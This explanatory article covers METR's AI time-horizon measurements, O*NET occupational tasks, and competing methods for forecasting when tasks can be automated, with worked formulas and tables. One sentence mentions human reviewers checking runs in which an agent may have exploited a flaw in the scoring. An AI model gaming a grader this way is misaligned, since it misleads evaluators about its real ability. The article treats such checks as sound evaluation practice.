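# Using AI time horizons to forecast when occupational tasks can be automated

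## What a time horizon measures and what an occupational task is

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measurement in 2025, and it is now one of the best-known indicators of AI progress. The longest horizon of any available system has grown roughly exponentially on METR's tests. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading systems had reached about a working week by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The average doubling time over the whole period since GPT-2 was closer to six months.

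A forecaster can use this growth to estimate when the time horizon will exceed the time a worker takes to do each task in a job. The forecast combines two sets of data that weren't designed to be used together. METR built its measurements to track what AI systems can do on their own, partly with dangerous uses in mind. The usual list of workers' tasks comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

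### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which is based on how long people take to complete test tasks. The study drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Most of the people timed, known as baseliners, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because completion times have a long tail of slow attempts, and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks they had no usable human times, so they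 used researchers' estimates.

This calculation excludes failed human attempts. Some of those failures had little to do with difficulty, since the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon slow tasks. But the attempts that remain tend to be quick, so the longest tasks probably look shorter than they are. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failures and got horizons 28 to 47 percent higher. The doubling time, which is the calendar time the best available horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of that analysis.

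An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight tries at each task. Six tries is standard for the newer measurements that METR posts on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores every try as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, a try succeeds when it reaches a threshold set at human performance. Human reviewers also check suspicious runs in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

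The last step is to fit a logistic curve to these results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's predicted chance of completing it, H is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fitting routine adjusts H and b until the predicted chances match the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why H is called the 50% time horizon. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) by the same amount, b. The success–duration curve is therefore a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of task length.

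A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of five tasks.

| Human time for the task | Successes in six attempts | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 5 | 83% | 91% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 67% | 64% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 0% | 6% |

The best fit puts H at about 103 minutes and b at 0.84. The horizon is a point on the curve between the tasks that the agent usually completes and those it usually fails, and no task in the set takes 103 minutes. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.84), or about 0.43. The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates, such as about 33 minutes for 80%.

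Real suites have many more tasks, some of them very similar. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so that a series of crosswords in different sizes cannot dominate the result. The straight line in log-odds is an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed it for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it close to correct except for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

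The estimates become much less certain near the top of a suite, where few tasks remain that the best agents fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite in use at the time.

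### What the test tasks are

The original study used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely holds a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours. In the other seven, from RE-Bench, a machine learning engineer has eight hours to get the best result possible on a problem such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does.

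Three tasks from the middle of the range illustrate the work. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts one data format into another, inferring the conversion rules from example files in both formats. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks start to resemble standalone paid projects at around one hour.

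The instructions and files for each of these tasks contain what a competent outsider needs, and a program can score the result. None of the tasks involves another person or a competing agent, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them. Kwa and colleagues list these features as differences from real work. A task must also be one coherent piece. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

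The suite has had to grow as the systems have improved. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier margins of error. The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, a model has to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers grade.

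### Common misreadings

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a co-author of the original study, starts from the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

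The time horizon describes an average over a collection of tasks, so a model can fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon, and its chance of success can vary among tasks of exactly that length. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the same system, and the task that someone wants to forecast may be much harder or easier than average.

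The collection is mostly software work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times are for people new to the project, who are closer to a freelancer or a new hire than to an experienced employee. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day of a professional's job, even within software.

### Occupational tasks in O*NET

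O*NET describes almost 1,000 occupations across the US economy and relies on workers in each one to keep the descriptions current, as *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* (2018) explains. Each description includes a list of task statements, each a single line describing a recurring activity. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 of them and distinguishes core from supplemental tasks.

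O*NET's *Task Ratings* file rates the task statements for 911 occupations on importance, relevance to the occupation, and frequency. The frequency scale has seven categories, which O*NET's *Task Categories* lists from "Yearly or less" through "Daily" to "Hourly or more". *Task Ratings* has no column for how long a task takes or how much of a worker's time it fills. Comparing an occupational task with a time horizon therefore requires a duration from another source, usually an estimate by people or by a language model.

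One also has to be clear about which duration is meant. An O*NET questionnaire for an occupation in childcare includes the statement "Meet regularly with parents to discuss children's activities and development." That line is the task statement. One meeting with one child's parents is a task instance, and the length of that meeting is the instance duration. The time share is the fraction of the worker's total hours that all such meetings take up together:

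time share = (instances per year × instance duration) / hours worked per year

The length of each instance of a task does not determine the task's share of working time, as two examples with invented figures show. If a worker holds 90 parent meetings a year at 20 minutes each, the meetings take 30 hours, or 1.7 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. The same questionnaire has a statement about helping children with eating, resting and toilet habits. If a worker does this 24 times in an eight-hour day, for five minutes each time, it takes up 25 percent of the day. This work is also physical, and METR's tests include no physical tasks.

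O*NET's frequency ratings do not show how long one instance of a task takes or what share of work time the task fills. "Hourly or more" has no upper limit, and "More than monthly" could mean 15 times a year or 45. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how long an instance takes can only roughly estimate the task's share of work time.

Confusing a task's total yearly hours with the duration of one instance can move a forecast by years. If the parent-meeting task were assigned a length of 30 hours, the yearly total, instead of 20 minutes, the length of one meeting, it would be 90 times as long. That is about six and a half doublings, which would delay the forecast by more than two years at one doubling every four months. METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems suggests that 20 minutes is the right figure, though one could reasonably object that the meetings are not so separate, because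 a worker can use what she learned in one meeting in the next.

### Joining the two

The method itself is short. A forecaster estimates the instance duration D of an occupational task and compares it with H₀, the best horizon available today at whatever success rate the work requires. If D is shorter, the task counts as within reach. If D is longer, the forecaster assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace, with a doubling time τ, and calculates the wait:

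years until the task is within reach = τ × log₂(D / H₀)

If the time horizon is four hours and doubles every six months, it will reach a 32-hour instance in three doublings, or a year and a half. Cotra projected the horizon this way in her January 2026 forecast. Starting from a horizon of about five hours and a long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, she calculated somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

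The method can give odd results. The parent meeting, at 20 minutes, is shorter than the 29-minute horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taken literally, the method implies that AI could already hold such meetings successfully about half the time that year.

Some forecasters nonetheless think task length can be used to predict when tasks will be automated, at least if the inputs are chosen carefully. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). A rival view is that success rates rise on tasks of every length at about the same time. If so, AI does not master short tasks before long ones, and forecasters should not try to predict a single date for each task. Other critics think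 that jobs differ too much from test tasks for the two to be compared at all. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier and the time horizons are far shorter.

Much of the disagreement concerns the three inputs. D depends on how long occupational tasks take and on how much work counts as one task. H₀ depends on whose working time sets the scale and on how reliable the work must be. It applies outside METR's suite only if results from software tests transfer to other occupations and to real job conditions. A fixed τ assumes that the trend will continue. The rest of the disagreement concerns the formula itself, which makes sense only if length is the right measure of how difficult a task is for AI.

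## The view that task length gives a timetable for automation

Some forecasters treat the growth of time horizons as a timetable for automation, in which AI becomes able to do short tasks first and longer ones later, at a pace set by the doubling time. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made this case in March 2025, the week METR published its first results. He projected that AI systems would succeed half the time on multi-week tasks by late 2028 and on multi-month projects two years later. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, Fox gave dates of 2028 for week-long tasks, 2029 for month-long tasks and 2031 for year-long tasks.

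### Why length might be what holds AI back

Todd wanted to explain why AI systems that could answer science and mathematics questions better than many experts had automated so little office work. He argued that most valuable work does not consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks. People have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for days or weeks. Even getting a shelf installed means deciding where it goes, choosing a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result. Todd thought the AI of early 2025 was very bad at all these steps, even when it had the relevant information.

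He also had some experimental evidence that time matters. In late 2024 an agent built on two leading models did better than human experts on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems in METR's suite, when each had two hours. The agent then stopped improving, while the experts kept improving and overtook it.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original study, suggests that agents had most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps but failed more often at stringing many steps together. Kwa and colleagues attributed the progress since 2019 to better reasoning, better use of tools, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out a task. If that is right, a model that can sustain its work for longer needs few new skills to take on a whole project.

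Todd expects a large economic effect once horizons reach several weeks. A manager could then supervise AI systems much as she supervises employees, and could take on hundreds at once. Projects longer than the horizon would also be possible, because people can divide them into shorter pieces. A doctoral thesis, for example, can be divided into pieces of a few weeks or months. Fox goes further, suggesting that a system with a one-year horizon might be able to solve any task in its field, since even very complex problems may split into year-long parts.

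The argument's weak step is going from tests to jobs. Todd describes jobs as long, vague and dependent on context, but METR's tasks vary mainly in length, so a longer horizon on them is direct evidence about only that property. He also supports the claim that jobs consist of long tasks with examples rather than measurements. If most occupational tasks took twenty minutes, like the parent meeting, length could not explain why AI hasn't automated them.

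### One scale, and objections that become delays

A time horizon can compare models released years apart, which few other tests can do. GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough to challenge a 2026 model, and a test suited to GPT-2 would be too easy to measure the newer model. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts both models on one scale. Going from GPT-2's two-second horizon to a 40-hour week takes about 16 doublings, and extrapolating to a month of work adds only two more.

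The exponential trend also gives its defenders a reply to many objections. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50%, but grew at a similar rate. They found lower success on messier tasks, and Todd points out that the rate of improvement there was similar too. Suppose the horizon for some harder kind of work is always k times shorter than the headline figure. That work then reaches any given length later by a fixed amount:

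delay = τ × log₂ k

τ is again the doubling time. For 80% success k is 5, so the delay is 2.3 doublings, or 16 months if horizons double every seven months. Todd put the delay at a couple of years. He expects tasks that need a lot of context to follow the same pattern, so by 2030 AI might succeed at well-defined one-month tasks half the time but still fail at messier work that requires high reliability.

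On this reasoning, showing that real work is harder than the tests only pushes the predicted dates back. To refute the timetable, a critic has to show that horizons for real work grow more slowly than those for the tests, or don't grow exponentially at all. Naam argues, for example, that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

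Todd thought it more likely than not that the trend would last until 2028, because he expected spending on computing power and research on algorithms to keep rising at least that long. He thought better planning, better scaffolds, and training data from agents already in use should lengthen horizons, as should better visual perception, since poor perception was holding back agents that use websites. He also expected growth to slow around 2030 if AI had not transformed the economy by then. His main worry was that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might work well on one-hour tasks but fail on long, messy ones, where good rewards are hard to define. He still concluded, "don't bet against straight lines on a graph."

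The AI Futures Project is the best-known group associated with this kind of forecast, but its recent dates rest mostly on trends other than time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler models extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgment, developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. The largest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. None of these models compares a time horizon with the length of an occupational task, so the forecast could be right even if task length doesn't give a timetable for automation.

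### What METR claims

METR is more cautious about jobs than the forecasters who use its chart. Kwa and colleagues projected that, if their results generalise to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. In its announcement, METR called progress very rapid but said "it is unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact." It also noted that AI systems in March 2025 could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

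METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR had seen no sign of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. METR also expects horizons at success rates above 80% to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks.

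METR rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon means all jobs can be automated, partly because most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks. Todd makes a similar point about jobs, but he treats their vagueness as a source of delay, while METR leaves open whether it would do more than delay automation.

### The measured doubling time

Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that the longest AI time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They worried that the 66 very short tasks might be producing the trend, so they repeated the analysis without them. The growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was then within 11 percent of the rate for the whole period.

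METR tested the trend again in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times on both suites, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
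|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both figures use the same old estimates for those models. Also, 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks come from the original, some of them revised. For models since 2023, the new suite gives a faster trend because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 percent, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

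The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. On either suite, the doubling time since 2024 is roughly half that since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed doubling times getting shorter on the original suite, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The newest figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 110 days, which Faisal reports from the 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they double every seven months. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had found the same tenfold growth in the Time Horizon 1.1 data and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

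METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons there start from different levels. The measurements support the claim that growth is exponential and has sped up since 2024. They don't establish a single doubling time, and a forecaster who assumes seven months will get very different dates from one who assumes 3.6.

### How long the best horizons are

The levels are less certain than the trend. METR's January 2026 release gave these 50% horizons, again with 95% intervals:

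| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |

The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, but the next models were soon too capable for those tasks to measure well. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was among the last estimates below METR's 16-hour limit for this suite. METR added its warning about that limit in May 2026, when it posted a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

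Faisal credits the news outlet The Information with the claim that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached a time horizon of a working week. At 40 hours, that is far beyond the range of the old task suite, so the figure depends on the new, longer tasks. The human completion times for those tasks are mostly estimates. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

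The claim fits the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a 12-hour horizon. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 40 hours in August and about 75 hours by 20 November. This check is loose because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and starting from those two ends gives 33 and about 410 hours in November. A working week is therefore a reasonable round number for the 50% horizon on tasks with checkable results, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

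Applying the original study's one-fifth ratio to 40 hours gives a horizon of about eight hours at 80% success. Naam compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google observe in their own work with estimates that convert each model's score on a broad index of AI benchmarks into a METR horizon. His ratios imply converted horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. The same kind of conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models available at the start of September 2026, so the 80% horizon is no more settled than the 50% one.

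### From a horizon to a date

The formula for the waiting time follows directly from steady doubling. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every τ months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/τ)

A task of duration D comes within reach when H(t) equals D. Dividing both sides by H₀ and taking the base-2 logarithm gives t/τ = log₂(D/H₀), and therefore

arrival date = today + τ × log₂(D / H₀)

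Suppose H₀ is 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and a task takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. The task is four times as long as the horizon, so the horizon has to double twice. At 3.6 months per doubling, it reaches 160 hours after 7.2 months, in late June 2027. At seven months per doubling, it does so after 14 months, in late January 2028.

On that date the best model would have an even chance of completing a typical 160-hour task from a suite like METR's.

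The duration of an occupational task also has to be in working hours, because METR measures working time. A calendar week has 168 hours and a working week has 40, a difference of about two doublings. Fox's dates fit either definition, which can easily confuse a reader. With a seven-month doubling time, they fit a 168-hour week if the projection starts from 12 hours in early 2026, and a 40-hour week if it starts from the long-run trend line, which was at only three or four hours by then.

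### Errors in the level and errors in the doubling time

Fox argues that it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16, because the slope of the trend is more important. The formula supports this. Because it uses the logarithm of H₀, an error in H₀ shifts the date by the same amount for a one-month task as for a one-year task. The difference between 12 and 16 hours is 0.4 of a doubling, which shifts the date by six weeks at the faster pace and about three months at the slower one.

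A much larger error is also tolerable if the task's automation is far enough away. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in METR's human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which shifts every date by about four months at the faster pace or eight at the slower one.

An error in τ multiplies the whole wait, so it does more damage the longer the task is. Starting again from 40 hours:

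| Length of the task | Doublings needed | Wait if τ is 3.6 months | Wait if τ is 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 1,800 hours (a working year) | 5.5 | 20 months | 38 months | 19 months |

Errors in the estimated horizon can still matter in short-range forecasts. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 2.3, the wait for the 160-hour task is four months longer than the forecast seven. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months even at the faster pace. Using a logarithm reduces the effect of these errors mainly in long-range forecasts, where a wrong doubling time causes the largest errors.

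In March 2025, the longest AI time horizon was about 50 minutes and the published doubling time was seven months. A forecaster who combined them would have expected a horizon of about six hours in November 2026, when the reported figure was around 40 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months from the same 50 minutes gives 39 hours, but this agreement is partly circular because the 3.6-month estimate draws on the later models. The 2025 forecast was still too low by almost three doublings, although its starting level was about right.

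Errors in the human times can also distort the doubling time if they vary with task length. ErnestScribbler found doubling times stable in every variation he ran, but he could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times. The measured horizons would then be too low, especially for the newest models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than measured.

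## The view that success rises across tasks of every length

A timetable based on task length only works if AI systems are much better at short tasks than at long ones. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies computing and the economy, argues that the difference is small for most text-based work. Its evidence is workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe two ways in which automation could spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and then does the same at longer ones. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of every length at the same time. A logistic curve can describe either pattern, but it falls more steeply with task length in a crashing wave. The group reads METR's results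 as a crashing wave, though METR doesn't use the term. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues released their first findings in spring 2026, from about 17,000 ratings, and revised them in July with more than 60,000.

### How the survey worked

The researchers asked GPT-4 which of 18,786 O*NET task statements described work that a text-only language model could speed up by more than 10 percent. GPT-4 selected 11,768, or 63 percent. GPT-5 then wrote six task instances for nearly all of these, each a scenario of up to about 150 words. It also checked that each scenario contained all the necessary information, needed only a written answer, and covered a meaningful part of the task statement.

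In one instance, which takes a worker about five minutes, a waiter must write three bills for a table of five because the restaurant's till has failed. The bills have to account for different taxes on food and alcohol and a happy-hour discount. In a four-hour instance, a worker must prepare a status presentation of 10 to 12 slides on a delayed software project. In a one-week instance, a training specialist must design a nine-month programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm, with a budget of $150,000 and staff on three shifts.

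The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, giving each the same prompt and a 700-word limit. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater first confirmed that an instance was realistic and representative, then scored answers from five different models and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

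Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 meant most or all of the answer needed redoing, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was superior. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success. The researchers discarded about 43 percent of the data for failed attention checks, repetitive scores and other signs of carelessness, and collected replacements. The resulting 60,845 ratings cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 task statements, or about 35 percent of the statements they started with.

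### Success by length, occupation and model

Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. Success rates were only slightly lower for longer tasks. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 53.4%.

Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation to check whether the curve looked flat because long tasks are common in occupations where AI does well. The curve became even flatter, with a slope of 0.17. Adjusting for differences between models and between raters changed it very little.

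The slope varies between O*NET's 22 job families and is statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of them. Some of those families may have too few ratings to reveal a slope, since the share was about three-quarters in the smaller first version, where farming, fishing and forestry had only 40 ratings. In that version, the slope was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.93, and close to average for computer and mathematical occupations, at 0.25. The near-average slope for computer and mathematical occupations counts against the idea that METR's curve is steep just because its tasks come from software.

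Overall success also differs by job family. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* gives a range from below 50 percent for legal tasks to above 70 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the parts of repair work that produce text, which makes it less surprising.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so the curve moved up without changing its slope. In spring 2024, the leading models succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70 percent. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones.

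### Why a flat curve distorts the time horizon

Doubling a task's length is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so in this survey it lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × 0.30, or about 0.08. Near a 60% success rate, that is a drop of two percentage points. A model that improves by two points has therefore doubled its time horizon, but a manager would hardly notice the difference in its work.

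Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's data and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The next table applies both slopes to a hypothetical system that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks.

| | Slope of 0.27 | Slope of 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-hour tasks | 58% | 52% |
| Success on ten-hour tasks | 53% | 34% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 47% | 15% |
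| 50% time horizon | 32 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 50% time horizon after success on one-hour tasks rises to 65% | 200 hours | 3.7 hours |

The same five-point improvement multiplies the horizon by 6.2 on the flat curve and by 1.6 on the steep one.

The curve for a typical single model on METR's tests is probably steeper than 1.08. METR's 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as its 50% horizons, and this ratio implies a slope of about 2.0. Fitting one curve to many models of very different ability tends to flatten it, which may explain the lower figure. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same effect in their survey but didn't find that single models had systematically steeper curves.

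The flat slope also explains the survey's very short doubling time. For the leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length. The doubling time is the cost of one doubling in length divided by the yearly gain:

τ = (0.308 × log₁₀ 2) / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months

This doubling time is shorter than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about 22-fold in a year, while a 60% success rate on a task rises to 69%. If the curve were half as steep and the models improved just as much, the doubling time would be half as long. On a nearly flat curve, the horizon could double every week with almost no improvement in the work. Mertens and colleagues argue for this reason that success rates are a better measure of progress than horizons.

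These coefficients imply horizons that are hard to take literally. For the leading models of the third quarter of 2025, the 50% horizon is about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, and the 80% horizon is less than three minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which came out that quarter. The 1,400-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because only a tenth of the survey's tasks took longer than 25 hours.

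The revision between spring and July shows how unstable such horizons are. The first version put the 50% horizon for spring 2024 at three to four hours, while the July coefficients put it at about 30 hours. But the predicted success rate on a three-hour task rose only from a little over 50% to 58%.

METR has encountered the same problem in some of its own work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives no horizon for tests of video understanding, because a video's length is too weak a predictor of how hard the questions are. METR (2026) also acknowledges in a note on the method's limits that time horizon does not suit every set of tasks.

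### Forecasting a success rate instead of a date

On a flat curve, a forecaster can still predict how often AI will succeed at a task of a given length in a given year. The survey's fitted equation for the leading models is:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

The table applies it to tasks at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of duration in the survey. The newest model in the data dates from August 2025, so every row after the first is a projection.

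| | 30-minute task | 2¾-hour task | 25-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 65% | 59% | 52% |
| Mid-2026 | 81% | 77% | 71% |
| Mid-2028 | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Mid-2030 | 96% | 94% | 93% |

Mertens and colleagues project that the leading models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, if the trend continues. Success here means minimally sufficient work.

Forecasters can still calculate an arrival date from the equation, but it depends mostly on the success rate they require. A task ten times as long reaches any given rate only nine months later, whereas raising the required rate from 50% to 90% adds more than five years. For a 25-hour task, the predicted success rate passed 50% in spring 2024, reaches 90% in the second half of 2029, and doesn't reach 99% until about 2035.

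Task length affects the date about as much on METR's trend, where AI reaches a given success rate a year later on a task ten times as long if horizons double every 3.6 months. The trend and the survey's equation differ more in how long AI takes to master a given task. On METR's trend, with a slope of 2.0, success on a task rises from 10% to 90% over about 7.4 doublings, or a little more than two years at that pace. In the survey's equation, the same rise takes almost 11 years. Mertens told Murray that such gradual change leaves time to adapt. The difference was smaller at METR's older doubling time of seven months, when the rise on its trend would have taken more than four years.

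Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow. That label looks premature, since horizons on METR's tests were still growing quickly more than a year after the survey's newest model came out. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Most of the survey's tasks had success rates between 40 and 70 percent, so there is little data to support the logistic formula's predictions above 90 percent. The researchers also tried a formula that assumes fatal errors accumulate as a task goes on, and got similar predictions.

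An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently AI performs each task. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, points out that a rate of two-thirds could mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at each task only some of the time. The survey data can't easily be used to tell these apart, because each rater saw one answer per model and nobody scored repeated attempts. If the first is closer to the truth, AI may still go from failure to success on a single task quite suddenly. The gradual rise in the average would then be made up of thousands of these sudden changes, and task length would not help predict when each one happens.

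### Whether the survey tests long tasks

The strongest reason to doubt the flat curve is that the survey's long tasks may not be long for an AI system. A model gets one prompt and writes one answer of at most 700 words, whether the task would take a person half an hour or a week. GPT-5 was also instructed to write scenarios that a good answer could cover in three pages. For the week-long instance, the model only has to describe a training programme, without interviewing the supervisors, negotiating with the union or revising the plan when a department objects. An agent on one of METR's eight-hour tasks has to do the whole job and recover from its own mistakes.

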